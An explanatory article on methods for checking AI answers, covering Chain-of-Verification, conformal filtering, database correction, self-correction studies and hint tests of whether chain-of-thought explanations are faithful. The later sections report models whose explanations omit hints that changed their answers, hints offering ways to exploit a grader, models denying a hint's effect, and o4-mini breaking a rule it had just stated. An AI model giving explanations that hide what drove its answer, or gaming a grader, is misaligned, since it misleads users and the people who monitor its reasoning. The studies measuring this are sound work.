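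Listing politicians born in New York is harder than checking where one of them was born. To make the list, a model has to go from a place to people, and it can easily include someone who has a strong connection to the city but was born elsewhere. ChatGPT's list included Hillary Clinton, who was born in Chicago, and Michael Bloomberg, who was born in Boston. The question "Where was Hillary Clinton born?" goes from the person to the place, and any short biography of her would answer it.

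The model's 70 percent accuracy on single questions also helps explain how many names survived. If it were equally accurate about correct and wrong names, it would confirm about 0.41 of the 0.59 correct names per list and lose the rest by giving a wrong birthplace. At most 0.89 of the 2.95 wrong names would survive. In the actual results, 0.38 correct names and 0.68 wrong names survived per list. Asking a model single questions with known answers can therefore give a rough idea of CoVe's effect before anyone uses it.

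The form of the question matters too. On the Wikipedia category lists, the factored version reached a precision of 0.22 with open questions, 0.19 with yes-or-no questions and 0.16 with yes-or-no questions from a fixed template. A difference of 0.03 on 55 questions could be chance, but Dhuliawala and colleagues also give examples of the likely cause, which is that the model agrees with a false claim in the question. ChatGPT correctly answered Washington when asked where John F. Kennedy Jr. was born, but said yes when asked whether he was born in Boston. The question "Did the war begin in 1848?" has the same weakness, and it puts the suspected error back into a prompt that was meant to exclude it.

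### Factored Verification

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, developed a similar method at Elicit, a company that makes tools for searching research papers. Their model checks each claim against a source instead of its own memory:

1. The model writes a summary that answers a question from eight paper abstracts.
2. For each sentence with a citation, a separate prompt shows the sentence and the cited abstracts, and asks whether they support it.
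3. The program collects the criticisms of unsupported sentences.
4. The model revises the summary in response to them.

In one example, a summary stated that a 2002 paper found shorter waiting times for some doctors' patients, but the abstract said only that the paper investigated whether they were shorter. GPT-4 caught the difference, which a reader could easily miss.

Checking claims separately helped ChatGPT, the weaker model, much more than GPT-4. On a benchmark of summaries with planted errors, ChatGPT was right 71.2 percent of the time when it checked each claim in its own prompt, and 63.3 percent when it listed and checked all the claims in one prompt. GPT-4 scored 76.2 percent with separate prompts, barely above the 75.5 percent it reached with an ordinary chain of thought.

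Revision reduced the estimated number of errors per summary from 0.84 to 0.46 for GPT-4 and from 1.55 to 0.95 for Claude 2. When GPT-4 instead looked for false claims in its whole summary at once and then revised it, the number of detected errors went up by 37 percent.

The estimates are rough. George and Stuhlmüller read about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts and agreed with all the verdicts of support but only 66 percent of the verdicts of no support, so they multiplied every error count by two-thirds. They used the same factor and the same kind of automatic check before and after revision, so some of the drop in errors may come from summaries that pass the check without being more accurate.

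### Answering the questions from documents

Hiding the draft from the model doesn't help if the model has learned the wrong date. It then needs a document with the correct one. In Dhuliawala and colleagues' tests, PerplexityAI, which could search the web, had a lower overall FActScore than CoVe but did better on the rarest facts.

Verify-and-Edit, another 2023 method, also combined questions with retrieval. According to *Can We Verify Step by Step for Incorrect Answer Detection?* (2024), the method edits an explanation only when the model's repeated answers produce no majority. The model then writes a question for each sentence, retrieves the three most similar sentences from a set of documents, and uses them to write an answer that replaces the original sentence. If the model gave the same wrong answer every time, its explanation would never be edited.

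*SoK* (2026), a survey of systems in which a model directs its own searches, warns that a model required to cite something may attach an irrelevant passage. It also estimates that the extra stage doubles the response time.

Supplying the right document doesn't make revision safe either. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested factored CoVe on questions about companies' financial reports, with the evidence supplied. They listed the points each answer had to get right and compared the answers before and after revision, averaging the results over three open models and three benchmarks.

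| Method | Missed points fixed | Correct points damaged | Extra calls | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check and revise in one pass | 8.1% | 6.7% | 1 | 3,417 |
| Factored CoVe | 11.7% | 4.8% | 4 | 11,960 |

CoVe raised the benchmark score by 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, and lowered it slightly in the ninth.

The benefit of revision depends on how good the draft is. If a set of drafts gets 80 of 100 points right, CoVe at these average rates would fix about 2.3 of the 20 missed points and damage about 3.8 of the 80 correct ones, leaving the answers worse. It would break even if about 29 percent of the points were missing or wrong. Guo and colleagues found that the rates vary between tasks, so the break-even point does too.

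### Hiding the draft from newer models

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a model to check its own solutions to mathematics, science and common-sense reasoning problems. In one, the model reviewed the solution directly. In the other, it wrote up to five questions about the solution, answered each in a separate prompt that contained the problem but not the solution, and then judged the solution against those answers. Each cell in the table gives the detection rate for wrong solutions, then the false alarm rate.

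| Model | Direct review | Questions answered with the solution hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 77% / 57% | 54% / 24% |
| Llama 8B | 59% / 23% | 76% / 32% |
| Llama 70B | 42% / 9% | 43% / 7% |
| Qwen 7B | 15% / 5% | 35% / 10% |
| Qwen 14B | 21% / 3% | 52% / 10% |
| Qwen 32B | 43% / 5% | 46% / 8% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 85% / 11% | 79% / 9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 88% / 8% | 85% / 4% |
| All | 55% / 11% | 59% / 11% |

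The overall gain is small, and the effect varies widely between models. The two smaller Qwen models approved almost everything in a direct review, and the questions more than doubled their detection rates. The GPT-OSS models were already good at finding errors, and with the questions they caught slightly fewer errors but raised fewer false alarms. If one solution in five were wrong, 84 percent of GPT-OSS 120B's flags would be correct with the questions and 73 percent without them.

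Better detection didn't necessarily lead to better answers. Samanta and colleagues also ran the full CoVe procedure, with up to ten rounds of questions and rewriting. Accuracy across all problems changed by less than one percentage point for five of the eight models, and Llama 3B gained the most, 6.5 points. GPT-OSS 20B didn't improve at all, although simply criticising and rewriting its solutions raised its accuracy by about 15 points.

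One possible reason is that the complete procedure left both the problem and the solution out of the prompt for each question. The model then cannot answer a question such as "Is the second equation correct?" It is safer to hide the draft but keep the user's question and any supplied documents in the prompt.

Other tests of CoVe outside factual recall have also been disappointing. *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) applied it to programming and story writing. The output became more varied for most models, but how well it met the requirements hardly changed. In a 2026 chemistry test, CoVe did not improve results.

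### Reasoning models that already recheck themselves

Reasoning models often stop in the middle of a chain of thought to recheck an earlier result. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), Long, Jiang and colleagues had GPT-5 label these rechecks in four open models' solutions to competition mathematics. Between 85 and 95 percent of them confirmed the earlier result, as did about 70 percent in a larger collection from other problems.

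A check that confirms a correct result isn't a failure, so these percentages don't show that rechecking is useless. Long and colleagues tested whether rechecks were needed by interrupting them with a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking". They found that most rechecks could be removed, but a few were worth keeping. Suppressing every recheck they detected shortened the reasoning of three models by 11 to 13 percent, but lowered average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Suppressing only those that resembled earlier rechecks that had no effect shortened the reasoning by 8 to 9 percent and changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 points.

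Checks that come after the first full answer seem to achieve less. *First Try Matters* (2025), a study of eight models, found that over 90 percent of these checks left the answer unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The models also did more checking on easy problems than on hard ones. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, and all five corrections were to formatting.

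Models can also state a rule correctly and then break it. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) had models reflect on failed attempts at an open-ended task and try again. In 85 percent of 567 new attempts, they failed in the same way as before. In one case, o4-mini wrote that it mustn't copy existing test items and then chose one. Reasoning models improved no more than the others.

A recheck within a chain of thought resembles the joint version of CoVe, because the earlier result is still in the context and the model can simply repeat it. A sentence such as "Let me verify this" is therefore weak evidence that an explanation has passed a real check. A reader can look at whether the model then recalculates a figure by another route, which is more informative than restating the same steps.

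### Training a model to check itself

CoVe needs several prompts for every answer. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trained models of 2 to 12 billion parameters to check themselves within a single response. Their method, VeriFY, builds a training example from a trivia question as follows:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that tests the answer.
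3. The first model answers the new question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the new question and answer in view.
5. The larger model decides whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if not, with a refusal.

Training on such examples could teach the model to repeat its own mistakes. Altinisik and colleagues therefore leave wrong answers in the text but don't train the model to write them. In the stricter of two versions, they train it to write only what follows the last wrong answer.

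With this stricter version, Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers fell from 22.0 to 10.0 percent of questions, and its correct answers from 77.0 to 74.7 percent. It declined to answer the rest. Across eight models, the share of wrong answers fell by 34 to 76 percent, while the share of correct answers fell by 1 to 6 percentage points.

For Gemma 2 9B, declining to answer whenever repeated samples disagreed worked almost as well as VeriFY, with 11.3 percent wrong and 74.0 percent correct. VeriFY's main benefit for that model is that it needs no repeated sampling. The difference was much larger for Qwen2.5 3B, where the sampling method declined so often that it answered only 14.8 percent of questions correctly, compared with 52.2 percent for VeriFY.

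Altinisik and colleagues kept a training example only if a correct first answer passed the consistency check or a wrong one failed it. The data therefore contains no examples in which the model confidently repeats an error and should have declined to answer, so it may keep making such errors. The examples also have to come from a model closely related to the one being trained. After training on examples from Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B declined only 1.5 percent of questions.

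### When CoVe is worth the calls

For CoVe to correct an error, a question has to cover it, the model has to answer that question correctly, and the revision has to use the answer. If these steps succeed 80, 70 and 90 percent of the time, CoVe corrects only about half of the errors. Measuring each rate on a sample of explanations with known errors shows which steps need work.

Coverage is easiest to improve, because the model can list the draft's claims and conclusions and write at least one question for each, rather than asking only about facts that are easy to turn into questions. The questions also have to test how facts relate to each other. Guo and colleagues give an example in which two figures in an answer both appear in a company's report, but the answer swaps what they refer to. Asking for the value of each item would reveal this error, but asking whether each figure appears in the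 report would not.

Hiding the draft works only if the questions don't reveal its claims. If the draft wrongly says that a war began in 1848, the question "How long did the war that began in 1848 last?" passes the error on to a model that never sees the draft. A program can search the questions for names, dates and numbers taken from the claims being checked, and have the model rewrite any question that reveals the expected answer.

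With n questions, the factored version takes n + 3 calls, and factor+revise takes 2n + 3. The answers don't depend on each other, so a program can request them all at once, and the user waits for only four or five stages regardless of the number of questions. Each question still adds to the total amount of text. In Samanta and colleagues' tests, checking with hidden solutions used between about 4,000 and 18,000 tokens per problem, while the first solutions averaged about 1,300.

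Anyone who uses CoVe should keep the draft. The revised explanation may have more accurate dates, but the model wrote it after reaching its answer, so a later test of what led to that answer requires the draft.

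## Acting on a failed check: delete, retrieve or rewrite

Suppose a check flags the claim that the Mexican–American War began in 1848. There are four common ways to respond:

| Action | Result for the flagged claim | Possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete it | The explanation no longer dates the war | Lost content, including true claims after a false alarm |
| Mark it as unverified | The date stays, with a warning | The reader has to check it |
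| Retrieve evidence and rewrite | A history book supplies April 1846 | A search and another model call; new errors if the source is wrong |
| Sample again | The model may write 1846 or repeat 1848 | More model calls; new errors |

The claim that Texas had been American for three years depends on the flagged date, so it has to be deleted, marked or recalculated too.

Marking suits claims with the verdict "not found", since many may be true. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes a system for engineering documents that retrieves more documents when its confidence in a claim is low, and marks whatever it still can't verify. The evidence for the system is weak, because Joseph didn't test the marking separately, and the three FActScores reported for engineering data (55.9, 60.8 and 71.4)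 are identical to scores that Dhuliawala and colleagues published in 2023 for Llama 65B's biographies.

### Deleting claims with a guarantee

Conformal filtering deletes low-scoring claims, using a threshold that keeps the error rate below a chosen target. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced the method, which works like this:

1. Collect explanations like those the system will filter, split them into claims, and label each claim true or false.
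2. Score each claim, for example by how many repeated answers contain it.
3. For each explanation, note the score of its highest-scoring false claim, or 0 if it has none. Keeping only claims above this score would remove all its errors.
4. Sort these numbers from lowest to highest. With n explanations and a target error rate α, the threshold is the number in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In each new explanation, delete every claim that doesn't score above the threshold.

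Suppose nine labelled explanations give the numbers 0, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target error rate of 20 percent, the threshold is the eighth number, 0.70, because 10 × 0.8 = 8. If the Texas claims score 0.95 (annexation in 1845), 0.85 (independence in 1836), 0.60 (war in 1848) and 0.55 (three years), the filter keeps the two true ones. A target of 10 percent raises the threshold to 0.90, which also removes the true claim about 1836. A target of 5 percent would require a tenth number, so with only nine the filter has to delete every claim. Keeping any claims at that target requires at least 19 labelled explanations.

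The method assumes that a new explanation resembles the labelled ones, so its number is equally likely to take any of the ten places when it is added to the list. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. The new number therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth labelled number, and in that case every claim above the threshold is true.

At least 80 percent of filtered explanations are guaranteed to contain no false claim, on average over many possible labelled sets. With a single small set, the share can be lower. When Mohri and Hashimoto set the threshold on 25 labelled answers at a time, the share of fully correct answers varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

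Tests of the method used GPT-4 and 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, the share of fully correct answers rose from about 25 to 80 percent, and the filter kept about half of the claims. One answer had listed four people called John Estes, and the filter kept only the blues guitarist. On mathematics problems, removing about 10 percent of the claims increased the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points.

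A language model usually joins the remaining claims into readable text, but it may add false claims in the process, as *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) warns. The guarantee holds only if this step adds nothing, so listing the remaining claims is safer.

### When new cases differ from the labelled ones

The guarantee can fail if the labelled claims come from a different model. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* set thresholds using claims written by GPT-4 and applied them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on mathematics. Replacing some true claims with plausible false ones also reduced this share sharply. Adding enough such false claims to the labelled set brought the share back to the target, but left many more answers empty. A new model, prompt or claim splitter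 is therefore a reason to label a new sample.

A filter that meets its overall target can also do worse on some topics than others. If history and medical questions were equally common, a filter could meet a 90 percent target with 98 percent of history answers and 82 percent of medical answers fully correct. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) calibrates by group, so that the guarantee holds for each group.

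Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied the filter to systems that search up to three times, using each search's results to write the next query. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Without filtering, 56 to 76 percent of answers were fully supported. With a 95 percent target, 96 to 97 percent were fully supported, but the filter kept only 4 to 31 percent of the claims and left 49 to 90 percent of the answers empty. An empty answer counts as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims.

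The results for GPT-4o-mini show how misleading this can be:

| Dataset and target | Answers with any claims left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with claims left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
| Natural Questions, 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |
| TriviaQA, 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA, 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |

The stricter target left most answers empty on Natural Questions and hardly improved the rest, but it made the remaining answers on TriviaQA much more reliable. The poor result may be due to the score, which multiplies a document's similarity to the question by its similarity to the claim. A sentence dating the war to 1848 is about as similar to a history book as one dating it to 1846. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* found that small entailment models, which score support more directly, did at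 least as well as language models with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The number of labelled examples matters too. Rehman and Yeh used 30 at a time, so a 95 percent target put the threshold at the highest of the 30 numbers, and a single false claim with a high score could set it for every answer.

### Correcting claims from a database

Filtering can only remove content. In *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning*, Polat, Kurban and colleagues (2026) tested a system that replaces wrong values with correct ones. They ran 528 prompts three times each on Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek v4 Pro and Qwen3-235B. A program extracted checkable values from the answers, such as molecular formulas, and compared them with scientific databases. When a value failed, the program gave the model the database value and had it answer again.

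Among answers that stated a formula the program could read, the error rate fell from 22 to 4 percent. Most of the gain came from the two open models, Qwen, which fell from 46 to 1 percent, and DeepSeek, which fell from 20 to 2 percent. Claude's rate fell from 10 to 8 percent and GPT-5.5's from 1 to 0 percent.

The overall improvement depends on how many errors the check catches and how many of those the model repairs. Of 1,000 formulas, 220 are wrong at first. The check catches 82 percent of these, about 180, and the model repairs 97 percent of those, about 175. That leaves about 45 wrong formulas, or 4.5 percent, close to the 4 percent that Polat and colleagues observed.

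False alarms can add new errors. Let e be the initial error rate, d the detection rate, r the share of caught errors that rewriting repairs, f the false alarm rate, and b the chance that rewriting breaks a correct claim after a false alarm. A wrong claim stays wrong unless the check catches it and the model repairs it, which has probability d·r. A correct claim becomes wrong only if the check flags it and rewriting breaks it, which has probability f·b. Therefore:

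new error = e(1 − d·r) + (1 − e)·f·b

The figure of 4.5 percent leaves out the second term, the harm done by correction. In a paired comparison of 444 formulas, correction fixed 86 and broke only 6. The formula relating the five rates is exact when they all come from the same claims, so the close match mainly confirms that the researchers measured the rates consistently.

Models repaired 80 to 97 percent of the errors that the program caught in formulas, formation energies (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements) and crystal symmetry groups, but the share of errors caught varied much more. The program caught only 19 percent of wrong formation energies during correction, so the error rate for formation energies fell only from 31 to 24 percent. Qwen got 59 percent of its formation energies wrong, but the program caught none of the 57 correctable errors. Half of Claude Haiku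 4.5's formulas were wrong, and correction had no effect because the model wrote formulas with subscript characters that the program couldn't read. Improving the extraction program would have helped more than improving the rewriting prompt.

### Finding an error without knowing the answer

Polat and colleagues compared four detectors on the same finished answers. The judge had no tools, and the two sampling methods used eight answers per prompt. Each cell gives the detection rate, followed by the share of flags that were correct.

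| Detector | Molecular formula | Formation energy | Crystal symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 92% / 51% | 31% / 55% | 69% / 20% |
| Judge | 71% / 86% | 53% / 53% | 38% / 67% |
| Disagreement between samples | 85% / 40% | 67% / 36% | 17% / 17% |
| Semantic entropy | 93% / 31% | 57% / 51% | 20% / 27% |

No detector was best throughout, but only the database check also supplied a correct value. To see how much this mattered, the researchers used disagreement between samples to look for formation-energy errors that the database check had missed. Detection rose from 19 to about 95 percent where the program could extract the values, yet the error rate didn't improve. Only 46 percent of the regenerated answers were correct. The method also flagged 94 percent of Claude Sonnet 5's correct values, because the model's samples varied even when its main answer was right. In the formula,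 d rose, but r fell and f rose. Using such a detector to trigger a database lookup might work better, but the study didn't test this.

Sampling again can still help when the model sometimes produces the right value. Generating eight answers and selecting one reduced the formation-energy error rate to 21 percent, slightly better than database correction, but took eight times as many model calls. It did worse on formulas. A model that has never learned a rare compound's formula is unlikely to produce it in any sample.

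### Retrieving on a flag or every time

A system can also put the reference value in every prompt, before the model answers. Correcting only flagged claims supplied 3.2 times fewer reference values for formulas and 8.4 times fewer for crystal symmetry than this approach did. But the program still consulted databases or reference tables for 59 percent of the claims it checked, and rewriting needed extra model calls. Polat and colleagues estimate that model calls for the whole experiment cost $46 when the system corrected flagged claims and $26 when it retrieved a value every time. Waiting for a flag therefore saves money only if retrieval itself is expensive.

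The comparison of accuracy depends on how missing values are counted. When the system retrieved evidence every time, 43 percent of answers gave a wrong formula or none that the program could read, compared with 25 percent when it corrected only flagged answers. But 65 percent of the unreadable answers did contain the correct formula, in wording that the program couldn't match to the compound, so a human reader would have rated retrieving every time more favourably. When the prompt told models to restate the reference value, only 1 percent of formation-energy answers were wrong or missing, compared with 33 percent for correcting only flagged answers.

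These tests supplied the correct record every time. A more realistic search found every molecule but only about a fifth of the crystals and formation energies, and sometimes returned a different crystal form of the same compound. Error rates for those values barely changed, and more than half of the answers gave no usable value.

A system that retrieves evidence only for flagged claims also fails to correct any error that the check misses. In *JuryProbe* (2026), judges without evidence accepted 40 of 190 false scientific claims. Checking the accepted claims against evidence reduced the number accepted to 3.

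If checking every claim isn't practical, disagreement between judges can show which ones to check. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that a verifier had accepted and found five errors, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Claims that a second judge disputed were wrong 27.3 percent of the time, compared with 2.2 percent for claims picked at random. These rates are rough because they are based on only five errors.

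### Harm from false alarms

The harm depends on how many correct claims a check flags and how often rewriting breaks them. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), a panel of models flagged 877 of 1,920 solutions, 505 of which had the right answer. When the models tried again with the panel's detailed feedback, they fixed 48.7 percent of the flagged wrong answers and broke only 3.6 percent of the flagged right ones, so the frequent false alarms did little damage. With e = 0.20, d = 0.97, r = 0.487, f = 0.33 and b = 0.036, the formula gives a new error rate of 11.5 percent, which matches the reported rise in accuracy from 80 to 88.5 percent.

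Hooman et al. (2026), in *VERGE*, had a less favourable result when they looked for symptoms that a model had missed in clinical notes. They flagged 571 negative findings that the model had been uncertain about, but only 53 were wrong. Review corrected 5 of the 53 and turned 35 correct findings into errors. Those 35 were only about 7 percent of the correct findings, but correct findings outnumbered wrong ones by about ten to one.

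A model that is almost always right has little to gain from correction. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 started with 100 percent accuracy on 35 physical constants, and correction lowered this to 97 percent (one constant) and 94 percent (two constants). Drops this small could be chance, but each followed a false alarm. Updating an outdated value in the checker's reference data eliminated both drops.

Even an up-to-date reference value can be unsuitable for checking an answer. Polat and colleagues' program flagged 116 values for band gaps, a property that affects how well a material conducts electricity, but 107 of them were correct. The models had given experimental values, while the database held calculated ones, which are typically 1 to 2 electronvolts lower. Models readily accept a supplied value, so rewriting the flagged answers to match the database would probably have replaced many correct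 values with less accurate ones. Recording how each reference value was obtained, and accepting answers that match either the experimental or the calculated value, would help prevent this.

### From a correct fact to a correct answer

Correcting facts doesn't necessarily correct the final answer. Polat and colleagues gave models 52 tasks whose answers depended on a checkable value, such as calculating a molar mass from a formula. The models answered 83 percent correctly without help and 80 percent with correction, a difference that could be chance. Of 205 audited flags, 203 concerned details that didn't affect the answer. Rewriting fixed only 28 percent of the wrong answers that came from a wrong value, because nobody had checked the arithmetic. It also made 8 percent of the right answers wrong.

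The researchers then had a program calculate the final quantity from the verified values. If the model's answer differed, the program gave it the calculated result. Accuracy rose to 90 percent. Almost all the improvement came from Qwen, whose accuracy rose from 73 to 100 percent.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

In 2023, researchers disagreed about whether a model could improve its answers just by reviewing them. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this by having models answer a question, criticise the answer and answer again, without any new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5 to 91.5 percent after one round and 89.0 percent after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8 to 38.1 percent after one round, because it often switched from the right option to another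 that looked relevant.

Some earlier studies reported large gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose to 89.7 percent. This procedure never changes a right answer, so f is zero. A real system can't do this without knowing the answers. In another study, the first prompt left out instructions that appeared in the feedback prompt. With a clearer first prompt, the initial answers scored 81.8 percent, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1 percent.

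*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) took the opposite position in its title. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence and concluded that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback or large-scale training, while prompting alone works only on exceptionally suitable tasks. *AhaPro* (2026) cites later work in which models corrected more errors when told where the errors were.

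The chemistry results mostly support Huang and colleagues. Self-critique raised the error rate for formation energies from 31 to 38 percent, making 55 correct answers wrong and correcting 35 wrong ones. Chain-of-Verification lowered the error rate for formulas from 21.7 to 18.8 percent and raised it for crystal symmetry from 5.8 to 6.0 percent. For formation energies, the program misread a minus sign in about a quarter of the Chain-of-Verification answers. With those readings corrected, the error rate was 29.5 percent, compared with 31.3 percent without Chain-of-Verification. Polat and colleagues didn't publish the same correction for self-critique, so misread minus signs may explain part of the rise to 38 percent.

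Results from other 2026 studies are more mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) tested 29 open models. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no reading questions, but in only 10 of 28 on school mathematics and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 70B corrected 35 percent of its wrong answers but changed 5.4 percent of its right answers to wrong ones. At those rates, revision raises accuracy only if initial accuracy is below about 87 percent, and the model's accuracy fell because it started at 89 percent.

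In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) found larger gains when answers were easy to check. In one task, models had to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of logical conditions all held. Solutions to this task are hard to find but easy to check. The table shows the share of all answers that revision fixed, followed by the share it broke. The Gemini column shows results for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tasks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the third.

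| Task | DeepSeek V3.1 | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Logical conditions | 14.5% / 0.4% | 3.0% / 0.0% |
| Difficult reasoning, open answers | 14.1% / 2.4% | 1.8% / 0.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 15.0% / 8.5% | 10.6% / 9.3% |

Both models improved on all three tasks, unlike the models of 2023, but Gemini's gains were small. In *SIRIS* (2026), newer models reviewed their own decisions on whether to keep a flawed simulator's recommendations. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15. Newer models can therefore gain from a review, but how much they gain varies considerably.

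Some apparent corrections only change an answer's format. In *The Calibration Floor* (2026), a second attempt raised the score of a model called Hy3 on school mathematics by 8 points, but no answer changed among the problems where the scoring program could read both attempts. Comparing the answers as well as the scores before and after revision shows whether the model corrected a mistake or only rewrote the same answer in a form the program could read.

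## Testing whether the explanation accounts for the model's own answer

A history book or other document can confirm the dates, but it can't show whether the model used them to answer "yes" to the Texas question. Asking the model why it answered "yes" only produces another explanation to check.

A checker can add a hint to the question, edit the written reasoning, or ask a similar question, and see whether the model's answer changes. These tests all require access to the model, and they must use its original explanation, not a version corrected afterwards.

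### Planting a hint

For the Texas question, a hint test could run like this:

1. Ask the question without a hint. The model answers "yes".
2. Ask again with a hint towards another answer, such as "A history professor told me that Texas was still independent."
3. Keep the case only if the answer changes to the hinted one, "no".
4. Check whether the explanation gives the hint as a reason.

If the model's explanation is now that the annexation was still incomplete, with no mention of the professor, it omits something that changed the answer. The acknowledgment rate, which many papers call the faithfulness rate, is the share of kept cases in which the explanation mentions the hint.

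Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and other biasing features changed models' answers even though the chain of thought never mentioned them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that when a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

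Young extended the test to 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Each model answered every question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The answer changed to the hinted one in 10,276 of them. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

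These rates describe the chain of thought, which users often don't see. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking text but only 28.6 percent of the answers that followed it. A checker therefore has to test the text that users will read.

The third step can also count changes that the hint didn't cause. Angdembay and colleagues hinted at the right answer to problems that a model had got wrong, and kept the cases where it switched to that answer. When asked once more without a hint, the model solved 59 percent of the same problems. Young's hints pointed to wrong answers and the models ran at temperature 0, so accidental matches should be rarer in that study.

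Repeated sampling is a better safeguard. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked each question ten times with the hint and ten times without it. They counted the hint as a cause only if it made the hinted answer at least 50 percentage points more common.

They also asked the models directly whether removing the hint would change the answer. Qwen3-8B answered yes almost every time and Qwen3.5-397B rarely did, largely regardless of whether the hint had mattered. A model's claim that a hint had no effect is therefore poor evidence that it had none.

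### Deciding what counts as an acknowledgment

Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways:

| Method | Cases classified as faithful |
|---|---|
| Search for 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
| The same search, then a vote of three model judges on cases without a match | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, judging whether the hint served as a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

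The second method can only add to the cases that the search accepts, so its higher rate follows from its design. The disagreement with Sonnet 4 is more informative, because it depends heavily on the kind of hint:

| Hint | Search and panel | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| Metadata attached to the question | 60.4% | 69.9% |
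| Unethically obtained information | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| A way to exploit the grader | 80.6% | 77.7% |

On opinions, the search and panel accepted 883 explanations that Sonnet 4 rejected, and Sonnet 4 accepted only two that they rejected. In a typical disputed case, the model mentions a professor's suggestion, works through the chemistry and reports that it also arrives at B. The search accepts the explanation because it mentions the suggestion, while Sonnet 4 rejects it because it attributes the answer to the chemistry.

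Young considers both readings defensible. Sonnet 4's reading seems better for finding out what produced the answer. The chemistry was the same with and without the hint, yet the answer changed, so an explanation that cites only the chemistry gives the wrong cause. A bare mention of the hint is still useful to someone monitoring chains of thought, because it shows that the prompt contained one.

The choice of method can also reverse a comparison between models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 with the search and panel but seventh with Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth to third. DeepSeek-R1 scored 94.8 percent with one method and 74.8 percent with the other, and Chen and colleagues had reported 39 percent for it. These figures don't measure the same thing, so they aren't directly comparable. Chen and colleagues also used different prompts and a different version of the model, so the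 classifier doesn't explain the whole gap.

No people labelled these cases, so the error rates of all three methods are unknown. Sonnet 4 can be too lenient as well as too strict. For example, it counted a remark about an answer's "expected format" as an acknowledgment of the metadata. Anyone running a hint test should have people label a sample, recording separately whether each explanation mentions the hint and whether it gives the hint as a reason.

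### Hints that act through the written reasoning

An explanation that doesn't mention a hint may still show how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), cited by Angdembay and colleagues, found that unmentioned hints still influenced answers through the chain of thought. In the Texas example, the professor's opinion could lead the model to look for reasons why the annexation was incomplete. If the model then concludes "no" from those reasons, the written argument did produce the answer, though it omits that the professor's opinion prompted the search for reasons.

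A checker can test this by keeping the written reasoning, removing the professor's hint from the prompt and having the model answer again. If the answer is still "no", the reasoning was enough to produce it. If it returns to "yes", the hint probably affected the answer directly.

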